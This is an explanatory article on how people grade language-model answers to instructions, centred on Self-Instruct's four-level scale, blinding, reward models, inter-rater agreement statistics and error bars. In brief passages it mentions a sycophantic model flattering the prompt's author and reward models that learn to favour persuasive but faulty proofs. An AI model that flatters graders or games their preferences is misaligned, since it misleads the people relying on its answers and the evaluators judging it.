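# Grading instruction-following outputs by human judgement, and why some tasks need specialist graders

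## What does it mean to grade a model's answer to an instruction?

In human evaluation of a language model, people read the model's output and judge its quality. When the output answers an instruction, such as a request to summarise a letter or write a short program, they judge how well it does what the person asked. Graders usually record this judgement on a short ordered scale, from an answer that fully does what was asked to one that is unrelated to the request. Any attentive reader can grade the answers to many requests. But some answers, such as programs or logical formulas, may look right to most readers and still be wrong, so their grades depend heavily on who does the grading.

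### Instructions, outputs and reference answers

An instruction describes a task in ordinary language. Some instructions also need an input, which is the material to work on. "Translate this sentence into French" needs a sentence, but "suggest a name for my cat" needs no input. The model's answer is the output. In *Self-Instruct*, a paper on training a model with instructions that the model itself generated, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) write this relation as M(I, X) = Y, meaning that model M should produce output Y when given instruction I and input X. They add that the boundary between instruction and input is not strict. "Write an essay about school safety" can be a complete instruction with no input, or it can be split into the instruction "write an essay about the following topic" and the input "school safety".

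A Y written in advance is a reference answer (researchers also call it a gold answer or a target). The equation suggests that each instruction has one Y. That is nearly true for "convert 85 °F to Celsius", but an enormous number of essays would satisfy the school essay instruction, so its reference answer is an example of success rather than a definition of it.

A newly trained language model, or base model, does not yet follow instructions. It has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on building a model for statistics, describes such models as "text-completion engines". Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape models after that first stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1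 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had received instruction tuning and further training, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and that his two terms ran from 2001 to 2009.

Instruction tuning, the first step in turning a language model into one that follows instructions, is further training on pairs of instructions and good answers. Developers join each instruction with its input into a prompt, add markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins, and train the model to reproduce the answer. The objective is still next-token prediction. The loss on an answer is the sum, over its tokens, of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token yₜ. Lambert explains that the data is the main difference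 from earlier training, and that the loss also leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests.

A base model tends to fail in ways that people can notice without training, such as wandering off the subject or not stopping. An instruction-tuned model produces text that looks like an answer whether or not the content is right. The grader therefore has to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it is what the person wanted, which is harder than checking whether the model responded.

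### Why an answer key does not settle the matter

Lambert also uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer, of the kind an early model would give, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. A longer answer, with headings, recommends dim lights for the last hour, the same wake time even at weekends, five to ten minutes of morning light, and talking to a clinician if the problem persists. Both are good, though they differ in length, layout and much of their advice. A third answer built around exercise and shorter naps might be as good as either. If one of these were chosen as the reference answer, the others would be no worse for differing from it.

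*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike different models' answers are, tested for requests of this type by asking people whether the query could reasonably allow for "several different, similarly valid answers". Even a very short request can pass this test. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, give the example "Name three cities in Europe". Someone who knew only forty European capitals could make 9,880 different correct lists, and nearly four in five of them would share no city with whichever one was in the answer key.

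The cities are still easy to grade, because a grader can look each one up in an atlas. Having many right answers and being hard to check are separate difficulties. Programming tasks often have both, because thousands of different programs may do the job and it takes skill to tell whether a given one does.

A mark of right or wrong is also too coarse for much of what models write. A model asked for three European cities may name only two, name three and add a true remark about where they lie, or name three and add a fourth that is not in Europe. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight ordered classes, from an exact match with the reference answer down to a contradiction of it. Few people could apply eight classes quickly and consistently, and scales for human graders are usually shorter. Wang and colleagues, for example, used four levels, from valid and satisfying to irrelevant or invalid.

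### Ways of scoring an output

An automatic metric is a fixed procedure that computes a score. The usual kind compares the output with a reference answer, by counting shared words or comparing numerical representations of the two texts. In *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of instruction tuning, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) write a model's instruction-following score as the average of Similarity(response, reference) over all test items. If the one-sentence sleep answer were the reference, the long answer would probably score badly. Other metrics need no reference answer. A set of tests can run a program and compare what it returns with the expected values. A few lines of code can check whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g, a constraint that Lambert gives as an example, but not whether the poem is good.

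In a graded rating, a grader scores one output on an ordered scale without comparing it to another output. Lambert's sample scale runs from 5, for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, to 1, for one that is incorrect or unhelpful. A single number can hide an output's particular strengths and weaknesses, so Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Instruct*, asked graders for five ratings of each output: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Under that scheme, the long sleep answer might earn a 5 for completeness and a 3 for conciseness, and the short one the reverse.

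A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two outputs to the same instruction is better. Visitors to the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) make this judgement when they send a request to two anonymous models and vote for one of the replies. The vote records only which reply the visitor preferred, and both may be bad.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It replaces the human grader and can return either a rating or a preference. Its prompt often includes a rubric, a written list of grading criteria that human graders can also use. Zhang and colleagues gave people and models the same questions and answer options, though the people also received guidelines and worked examples.

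### Who grades, and what a grader has to know

The task author is the person who wrote the instruction and knows what it was meant to produce. A specialist is trained in the task's field, such as a lawyer for a contract or a programmer for a script, and may also be the task author. Crowd workers sign up through online platforms that pay by the task or the hour and usually do not check workers' subject knowledge.

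Careful projects screen their crowd workers. For *HELM Instruct*, Zhang and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $0.38 per graded output, or $22.80 an hour at one output a minute. They kept only workers whose ratings fell within one point of the researchers' own on more than 85% of a 17-item trial. Passing such a trial is decent evidence that a worker reads attentively and uses the scale as the researchers intended, but not that the worker knows contract law, unless the trial items covered it.

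A grader needs to know what the person wanted and how to tell whether the output is correct, and people often have one kind of knowledge without the other. Suppose a woman asks for a script that sorts her holiday photos by date. She knows that she means the date she took them, not the date she copied them to her laptop. But if she cannot program, she cannot tell from reading the script whether it will use the right date, or whether it will overwrite one photo with another of the same name. Running it would give her some evidence, but could damage the photos. Her neighbour, a software engineer, would quickly spot the overwriting but might well approve a script that sorts by the wrong date.

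Tasks differ widely in how much of each they demand. The sleep question needs little expertise for most of its answers, but if the person asking works night shifts, the advice about morning light may be wrong for her, and only somebody who knows her situation would mark it down. Translation from first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about "all" and "some", is at the other extreme, since what the author wants is hardly in doubt. The formula ∀x ∃y Loves(x, y) means that everybody loves somebody, possibly a different person in each case. With the quantifiers reversed, ∃y ∀x Loves(x, y) means that there is one particular person whom everybody loves. Both translations read equally smoothly, so a grader who cannot read the symbols cannot tell which one is correct.

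Wang and colleagues asked task authors to grade the outputs because they judged that neither automatic metrics nor ordinary crowd workers were adequate for tasks of this sort, which included program writing and logic. Task authors know what their instructions were for. They can check the output only to the extent that they write instructions in fields they know, which seems likely for researchers writing their own test set and much less likely for the general public. A specialist can check the output but has to infer the intent from the wording of the instruction, perhaps with the help of a reference answer. Task authors may also be biased. Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is that a sycophantic model, one that flatters people or agrees with them too readily, may please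 the prompt's author most of all.

### What depends on the grade

Judgements of outputs decide which model people call better. Votes cast on Arena produce a public leaderboard, which every major AI laboratory uses, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). By then, the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

Grades also enter the training of models. The simplest use is to select examples for instruction tuning, and Han and colleagues accordingly express the quality of a hand-made training set as the share of its instruction-answer pairs that a human judge rates at or above a chosen threshold. Ratings can also become preferences. Lambert describes a method in which developers take several outputs to one instruction and pair the highest-rated with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. From many such pairs they fit a reward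 model, which gives every output a number r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under this formula, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that a grader prefers A. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula has no term for correctness. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in such data is often just better than the alternative shown, and that both can be wrong. Training can still work with a fair number of such pairs. Systematic errors are more worrying. If graders regularly prefer a persuasive but faulty proof to an awkward but sound one, the reward model will reproduce that preference, and the updates will push the language model towards persuasive faulty proofs. Where a computer can check the final answer, as in much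 of mathematics, developers can bypass the grader and reward correct answers directly, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human grades then matter most for work that a computer can't check in this way, much of which is professional.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories that need their judgement to teach and grade models. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, more than seventeen times what the screened crowd workers on *HELM Instruct* would have earned if they had graded one output a minute.

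## How did the authors of Self-Instruct grade outputs from valid to irrelevant?

Self-Instruct trains GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, to follow instructions using examples that GPT-3 wrote. Wang and colleagues started with 175 handwritten tasks and prompted the model to write new instructions, inputs and answers. They then discarded near-duplicates and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining 52,445 instructions.

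One of the authors checked 200 of the training examples in Self-Instruct and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable, so it was far from obvious that a model tuned on them would be useful. The authors tested the model on an existing benchmark, Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), but most of SuperNI's tasks come from research and lean towards classification, which means sorting a text into one of a few categories. People mostly use language models for other things, so the authors also wrote their own test and graded the answers by hand.

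### The 252 tasks

Some of the authors listed areas in which people might use a language model, such as email, social media, productivity tools, entertainment and programming, then wrote instructions for each. They deliberately mixed long and short instructions, and some tasks involve bullet points, tables, code or equations. The set has 252 instructions, each with one instance, which consists of an input (if the instruction needs one) and a reference answer. For example, one instruction asks for a user story, a short description of a software feature from the user's point of view. The input is "Gmail", and the reference answer is about recovering a forgotten password.

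The test has only one instance per instruction, so it covers many kinds of request thinly. A model gets one try at finding a colour code and one at writing about a road trip, and a lucky or unlucky answer counts in full. This seems sensible for a general test, but the results don't measure how good a model is at any particular kind of task.

The authors and their labmates had also written the 175 tasks that started off the training data, so the test could easily have ended up too close to them. Wang and colleagues checked this with ROUGE-L, an automatic metric that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For each of the 175 instructions, they found the most similar instruction in the test. The average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for SuperNI's test. Only one instruction, "answer the following question", appeared word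 for word in both sets, and the questions after it were different. The 252 test tasks were therefore not copied wholesale, but they do resemble the starting tasks more than SuperNI's do. Part of the difference may come from the size of the tests, since a close match is more likely among 252 tasks than among SuperNI's 119. The rest is probably because people from the same group wrote both the starting tasks and the 252 test tasks.

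Because the tasks called for different kinds of expertise, the authors had two of the people who wrote the instructions grade the outputs. The authors call them experts, though many of the 252 tasks, such as giving tips for calming nerves before a class presentation, need no expertise to judge. Having the same two people grade every task at least allowed a single standard throughout.

### The four levels

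The graders judged whether each output "accurately and effectively completes the task", and recorded the judgement as one of four letters:

- A: the output is valid and satisfying.
- B: the output is acceptable, with minor errors or imperfections.
- C: the output addresses the instruction but has significant errors.
- D: the output is irrelevant or invalid. An output that merely repeats the input belongs here.

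Wang and colleagues also assign level C when GPT-3 produces a valid answer and then continues with irrelevant text. So a C can mean a wrong answer, which needs a better model to fix, or a right answer with extra text, which a developer can often fix by cutting the text off in the right place.

The scale has no middle level like the 3 on a five-point scale, so an undecided grader has to choose between B, which counts as acceptable, and C, which does not.

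### How the two authors did the rating

Wang and colleagues collected one answer to each of the 252 instructions from each of eight models, for a total of 2,016 outputs. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. At a minute per output, one person would take about 34 hours to rate them all.

The two graders first agreed on how to apply the four levels, then rated every output independently. Each row of their Google spreadsheet held the instruction, the input, the reference answer, one output and a menu for choosing the letter grade. The sheet did not identify the models, and their outputs for each task appeared in random order.

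Both graders wrote some of the instructions and both rated every output, so each presumably rated some outputs for tasks that someone else had written. For those tasks, the grader was in the same position as an outside specialist. It is therefore accurate to say that the task authors graded the outputs if this describes the two graders together, but it is only partly true of each grader individually.

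The published results use one grader's ratings. Wang and colleagues did not average the two sets or settle disagreements by discussion. The second set served as a check, and they report that its trends were the same. (The two graders agreed better on whether an output was acceptable than on its exact letter.)

### What separates an A from a B, C or D

One task asks the model to complete a famous saying that begins "two things are infinite". The reference answer continues "The universe and human stupidity; and I'm not sure about the universe", and attributes the line to Albert Einstein. Wang and colleagues published a picture of the spreadsheet with six outputs for this task and the letter grade each received.

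Two of the outputs contained only the words "the universe and human stupidity". Both got a B, which is reasonable, because half the saying is there and the joke is missing. A third output began with the same words, then repeated a different saying about schooling and education many times. It got a C. It would presumably have got a B if the software had cut it off after the first line, so the grade depended partly on how the researchers collected the text. A fourth output had both halves of the saying, with "the former" in place of the second "the universe", and got an A.

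The grades for the last two outputs are harder to explain. One was "The universe and human stupidity are both infinite", attributed to Einstein. It got an A, though it also lacks the joke and doesn't use the original wording, which the instruction explicitly asked for. The other was the same except that it left out "are both infinite", and it got a B. Perhaps the grader gave some credit for a complete sentence. A stricter grader would have given both a B. If the A was a mistake, it makes no difference when A and B are counted together.

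The colour task is a clearer example of a B. CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, can represent a colour as six digits in base 16, two each for red, green and blue. The task was to find the code for "A light red color with a medium light shade of pink". The reference answer, #DB7093, is a dusty pink with 219 parts red, 112 green and 147 blue (the maximum is 255). GPT-3 tuned with Self-Instruct answered #ff66cc, or 255, 102 and 204. The extra blue makes this a bright, purplish pink. The code is valid and the colour is a pink, but few people would call it light red. Because the two codes look nothing alike, the grader had to see or picture the colours to know that the answer was close.

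Jira is a program teams use to track jobs, each recorded on a "ticket". Given the instruction to write a ticket for "New Employee onboarding", the same model wrote a polite letter from an employee of a few months, asking a manager how onboarding works. This got a D. Nobody could do any work from the letter, though a hasty reader might have called it relevant with significant errors because it is fluent and about onboarding. The reference ticket lists a desk, a chair and a computer to prepare, accounts to create and access to grant. To count as relevant on this scale, an output evidently has to attempt the requested job, not just be on the right subject.

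The model did attempt an outline for a blog post about last-minute gifts. The outline read "Introduction", "List of Gift Ideas", "Conclusion", and got a C, presumably because it would suit any post about gifts and gives the writer no specific ideas. An incorrect English translation of a logical formula also got a C, since it was at least the right kind of sentence. Another task was to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, such as "David dons a derby daily". The model only corrected "everyday" to "every day", and its output got a D for repeating the input.

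The line between B and C matters most, and the published examples are least clear there. One instruction asks for examples of what people say when someone arrives safely. The model gave only one, "Thank God, I made it", which the traveller would say rather than other people, and got a B. Another asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. The model gave only one question, about service at the front desk, with four possible answers, and got a C. Both outputs supplied one item where the task required several. The difference is defensible, because a single phrase is still usable and a questionnaire with one question hardly is. But another careful grader could easily have given both outputs the same letter.

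The Gmail user story shows how the graders used the reference answers. The model's story was about sending emails to friends and family, attaching files and searching the inbox. The reference answer is about passwords and includes none of this, but the output still got an A. The grader was right to treat the reference as only an example, but this meant that the grade depended mostly on the grader's own sense of a satisfying user story.

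### Within five points of InstructGPT-001

The authors' main yardstick was InstructGPT-001, an early OpenAI model that also started from GPT-3. OpenAI had tuned it on answers written by people, with the help of private data from users. The authors also graded two later versions, 002 and 003, and versions of GPT-3 that they had tuned on two public collections of research tasks, SuperNI and the data behind a model called T0. These are the counts from the grader whose ratings they published:

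| Model | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI data | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct and SuperNI data | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 63.9% |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 68.7% |
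| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 82.5% |
| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88.1% |

The Self-Instruct model produced 161 acceptable outputs and InstructGPT-001 produced 173. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues round to 5. They came this close to a commercial model after spending about $600 on generating the training data and $338 on tuning.

A gap of 12 outputs out of 252 is small, though. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 4.2 points for the difference, but the true figure is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same instructions. With another 252 instructions of the same sort, the gap might have vanished or doubled. The grades are good evidence that the two models were in the same range, but only weak evidence of the exact distance between them. The lead over GPT-3 tuned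 on SuperNI data is 22.6 points, more than five standard errors, so chance in the selection of instructions can't plausibly explain it.

The size of the gap also depends on which grades count as acceptable. If only an A counts, the Self-Instruct model scores 44.4% and InstructGPT-001 scores 50.8%, so the gap grows to about 6 points. Wang and colleagues counted only A's when they used the same kind of grading to study the training data. GPT-3 tuned on only the 175 handwritten tasks got an A on 31.0% of the instructions. Training on the full generated set raised this to 44.4%, with almost all the improvement coming from roughly the first 16,000 instructions. When InstructGPT-003 rewrote the answers in the training data, the share of A's rose to 54.4%. The better cut-off depends on how the output will be used. Someone who plans to edit it anyway can accept a B, but someone who will paste a colour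 code straight into a web page would prefer an A.

Adding SuperNI's research tasks to the Self-Instruct data reduced the number of acceptable outputs on this test from 161 to 137, although it raised the model's score on the SuperNI benchmark.

### What blinding protects against

The graders had invented the method they were testing, so they had an interest in its success. Hiding the models' names prevents the simplest form of bias, in which a grader gives a doubtful answer a B instead of a C because it came from the favoured model. Randomising the order keeps graders from identifying the Self-Instruct model by its position, which they would soon have learned if it had always come third. It also spreads out the effects of tiredness and of whatever the grader has just read.

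A grader may still recognise a model by its style. Untuned GPT-3 tends to repeat itself and run on, which graders would soon notice, but this hardly matters because its outputs were bad anyway. Recognising the Self-Instruct model would matter more, and the authors might have learned to recognise its style, since they had read a good deal of the text that GPT-3 generated to train that model. A simple check is to ask the graders to guess which model wrote each output and see whether they do better than chance.

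In the published picture of the spreadsheet, the outputs for the Einstein task are in consecutive rows, so the grader could see several models' answers at once. This could distort the ratings, since a mediocre answer looks better beneath two terrible ones. But seeing the answers together also makes it easier to grade similar answers consistently, and the two identical Einstein answers did get the same letter. The effect on the totals is hard to guess.

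The authors influenced the result mostly before any rating took place, so blinding the graders could not have removed that influence. The same small group chose the areas, wrote the instructions and the reference answers, set the standards and devised the training method. Their idea of a useful request shaped both the 175 starting tasks and the test, which probably gave the Self-Instruct model some advantage over models tuned on research tasks. It is less clear whether this helped against InstructGPT-001, since OpenAI's data came partly from real users, whose requests may have been just as close to the test. All three InstructGPT models still received better grades than the Self-Instruct model.

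Authors can also miss errors. One of the training examples that Wang and colleagues present as valid in every respect explains how to tie shoelaces to people who have never done it. Its instructions are to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end. A grader could see the problem without specialist knowledge by patiently following the steps.

### Later uses of the instructions and the scale

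Other researchers soon reused parts of this evaluation, but rarely all of it. The closest copy came in April 2023, in *LaMini-LM*. Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) trained a family of small models on 2.58 million instructions and graded them on 114 of the 252 tasks, using the same four letters and hiding the models' names. Their graders were eight outside experts, which removed the worry about people marking their own work, but these experts had not written the tasks. Wu and colleagues also had them grade 400 examples from each part of the training data on the same scale, a finer check than the yes-or-no questions Wang and colleagues had used on theirs.

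*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of public training sets, combined the 252 instructions with 80 written for a model called Vicuna. Its human raters judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own. This keeps the distinction between B and C, but not those between A and B or between C and D.

The instructions became much better known than the scale. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a public test that resembled the requests people had typed into an online demonstration of a model called Alpaca. They could not release the real requests for privacy reasons, so they pooled 805 instructions from existing sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna. Prompted language models compared each output with one from text-davinci-003 (InstructGPT-003 in the table above) rather than giving it a letter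 grade, and the score was the percentage of comparisons that the new model won. To check the method, Dubois and colleagues paid screened crowd workers to make the same kind of comparison, at a cost of $242 per model. These workers judged answers to the same Self-Instruct instructions that had led Wang and colleagues to rule out crowd workers, but their task was easier because they only had to pick the better of two outputs.

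The same 805 instructions make up AlpacaEval, which became a standard test of instruction following. Some researchers have continued to use the 252 Self-Instruct instructions separately. *CoachLM* (2023), a study of how to improve training data, kept their human-written reference answers and used GPT-4 to compare pairs of outputs. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) lists AlpacaEval and the Self-Instruct set as two of its tests. Good results on both are not independent evidence, because AlpacaEval includes every instruction in the Self-Instruct set.

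AlpacaEval was still in use in December 2025. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), a model judge scores three answers to an instruction from 1 to 10 each. The basic requirement in its prompt is that an answer should show an understanding of the instruction and stay on topic. By then the 252 instructions and their reference answers had been public for more than two years, and newer models may well have been trained on them.

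## How reliable are such grades, and what do they measure that comparisons do not?

A second careful grader would change some of the letter grades, and a different set of 252 instructions would raise some models' totals and lower others. Statisticians measure the effect of the graders with agreement statistics and the effect of the instructions with standard errors.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of outputs to which both graders give the same grade. It can mislead, because graders who never read the outputs would still agree on some of them. Two people who each accept 90% of outputs at random will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

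Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned letters at random, in the same proportions as in their actual grades. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance.

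Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.57 in their main text and 0.58 in their appendix for the four letter grades. Kappa rose to 0.75 when they merged A with B and C with D, leaving only a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. By common convention, both 0.57 and 0.58 count as moderate agreement, and 0.75 counts as substantial.

Across all eight models, the grader whose ratings were published gave 801 As, 280 Bs, 476 Cs and 459 Ds. If the other grader used the letters in similar proportions, the two would have matched on 28% of outputs by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 means that they matched on about 69%. They agreed on whether an output was acceptable about 88% of the time. Only one of them accepted the remaining outputs, roughly 250 of the 2,016.

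### A worked example

In the hypothetical table below, two graders have rated the same 100 outputs. Each cell shows the number of outputs that Grader 1 gave the row's letter and Grader 2 gave the column's letter. The table's statistics are close to those of Self-Instruct.

| | Grader 2: A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: A | 28 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
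| C | 1 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 23 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 35 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 100 |

The graders agree on the 28 + 12 + 13 + 15 = 68 outputs along the diagonal, so p_o is 0.68. Grader 1 gave an A to 36% of the outputs and Grader 2 to 35%, so by chance both would give an A to 0.36 × 0.35 = 12.6% of them. The same calculation gives 5.3% for B, 5.1% for C and 3.6% for D, and the four add up to a p_e of about 0.266. Kappa is therefore (0.680 − 0.266) / (1 − 0.266) = 0.56.

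Of the 32 disagreements, 30 are between neighbouring letters. Thirteen are between A and B and eight are between C and D. These 21 disappear if the grades are reduced to acceptable (A or B) and unacceptable (C or D). The graders then agree on 89 outputs, compared with 51 expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.77.

Ordinary kappa makes no distinction between an A–B disagreement and an A–D disagreement. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a study of how to compare automatic evaluation with human judgement, recommends agreement measures that count near misses as less serious on ordered scales. Weighted kappa does this with a penalty w for each kind of disagreement:

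κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

In this formula, o_ij is the observed share of outputs in row i and column j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so an A–C disagreement gets four times the penalty of an A–B one. In the example, the average quadratic penalty is 0.38, compared with 2.56 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.85, while linear weights give 0.73.

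The same 100 pairs of grades therefore give kappas from 0.56 to 0.85. A published kappa means little unless the reader knows how many levels the scale had and how the researchers weighted disagreements. Neither kind of weighting suits the four-level scale perfectly, because both give A–B and B–C disagreements the same penalty, though only a B–C disagreement affects whether the output counts as acceptable. The two-level kappa is the most relevant to a result stated as a share of acceptable outputs.

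Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the outputs. Each grade becomes a rank, with tied outputs sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. Grader 1's 36 As occupy ranks 1 to 36, so each gets 18.5, and the 22 Bs each get 47.5. ρ is the covariance of the two lists of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 0.84 in the example, and Wang and colleagues report 0.81.

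Spearman's ρ can be high even when one grader is much stricter than the other. If one person grades three outputs A, B and C, and another grades them B, C and D, ρ is a perfect 1 although they never agree on a letter, and kappa is −0.29. Spearman's correlation also works badly when many grades are equal. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, had three people rate outputs on a three-level scale, and on average 56% of the pairs of ratings were ties. On one task every output got the lowest rating, so there was no ranking to correlate. The researchers switched to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that two sets of scores either order the same way or both tie.

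### What agreement figures leave out

Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as the graders. In the worked example, 89% agreement on acceptability gave a kappa of 0.77, because each grader accepted a little over half of the outputs. If both had accepted 88%, which was InstructGPT-003's share, the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.48.

The Self-Instruct agreement figures appear to cover all eight models together, which probably inflates them. Graders can easily agree that untuned GPT-3's rambling is bad. They would probably have agreed less often on the outputs of the two or three best models, where the differences are subtler.

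In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written continuations of encyclopedia and news articles on a five-point scale, and Spearman's correlation between their ratings was only 0.518. Their ratings were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time, but two people choosing evenly at random among five levels would be that close 52% of the time.

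Graders can disagree about single outputs and still produce very stable averages, because their individual quirks mostly cancel out over many outputs. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), a study of how people judge automatic summaries, found a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for any number of graders) of just 0.22 for ratings of coherence. But when the researchers split the judgements into halves, each system's score was nearly the same in both, with a reliability of 0.96.

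This probably also explains why Wang and colleagues' second grader found the same trends as the first. The two graders disagreed on about 250 outputs, or about 31 per model, far more than the 12 outputs that separated the Self-Instruct model from InstructGPT-001. But if each grader was sometimes the stricter one, most of these disagreements would cancel out within a model's total. If one grader was always stricter, all eight totals would move in the same direction and the models' ranking would usually stay the same.

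Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two people who can't read logical symbols might both give an A to a fluent mistranslation of a formula. In Self-Instruct, the two graders also settled their standards together beforehand, which should raise their agreement whether or not the standards were good.

### How much 252 instructions can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the test could have contained. If a model succeeds on a share p of n questions, the standard error of that share is

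SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 252 instructions and a share near 50%, the standard error is 3.15 percentage points and the interval is about ±6. The Self-Instruct model's 63.9% is therefore consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 58% to 70%.

Comparing two models on the same instructions is more precise than comparing them on separate tests, because an instruction that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If exactly one of the two models gives an acceptable output on a share d of the n instructions, and the gap between the models is δ, the standard error of the gap is √((d − δ²) / n). For d = 25% and δ = 5 points, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for independent samples. The 95% interval still runs from about −1 to +11 points, so a 5-point gap could be due to chance.

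Suppose InstructGPT-001 alone succeeded on 37 instructions and the Self-Instruct model alone succeeded on 25. This matches the real difference of 12 and means the models differed on 62 instructions, about a quarter of the test. Sixty-two tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The models' totals do not show how many instructions they actually differed on. If they had differed on about 36, the same gap of 12 would have just passed the usual threshold for significance.

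A quarter is a realistic guess, though. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is about 0.22 for these two models, so they would differ on about 22% of the instructions. The rule comes from automatically scored tests, so applying it to human grades is an extrapolation.

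Adding items to a test improves precision slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If two models differ on a quarter of the items, an observed gap of 5 points becomes significant at around 380 items. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points needs about 780. Smaller gaps soon require more items than human graders can practically grade. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models statistically, notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

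Researchers can also ask each model the same question several times and average the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sida Wang estimates that averaging reduces the smallest statistically significant gap between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Running a thousand extra programs takes little computing time, but a human grader has to read every extra answer.

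Wang and colleagues collected a single answer at temperature zero, which removes most of the variation between runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it turns variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't average away. A model that chooses the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time at normal temperature will always choose it at temperature zero, and one that chooses it 40% of the time never will. In Miller's example, this triples the minimum variance of the scores. If people use a model at a higher temperature, its behaviour may also differ slightly from what was graded at temperature zero.

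These intervals already account for a grader's random errors, which add to the variation between outputs. They don't account for a grader's consistent preference for one model's style, or for the same few people having written every instruction. Even a narrow interval would therefore apply only to the kinds of request those people tend to write.

### Why letter grades do not average

The letter grades give only an order, and the step from C to B may not be the same size as the step from B to A. Converting them to numbers, say 3 for an A down to 0 for a D, and publishing the mean treats those steps as equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on analysing ordinal data in research on how people use computers, stresses that the levels carry no information about distance.

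Suppose one model gets 50 As and 50 Cs and another gets 100 Bs. Both average 2.0, but only because the numbers assigned to the letters are equally spaced. The second model is much better for someone who edits every draft anyway and for whom a B is worth 2.8, while the first is better for someone who needs to use the answer unedited and for whom a B is worth only 1.2. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that averaging can even reverse the true preference between two systems, and that nobody can verify that a grader perceives the steps as equal.

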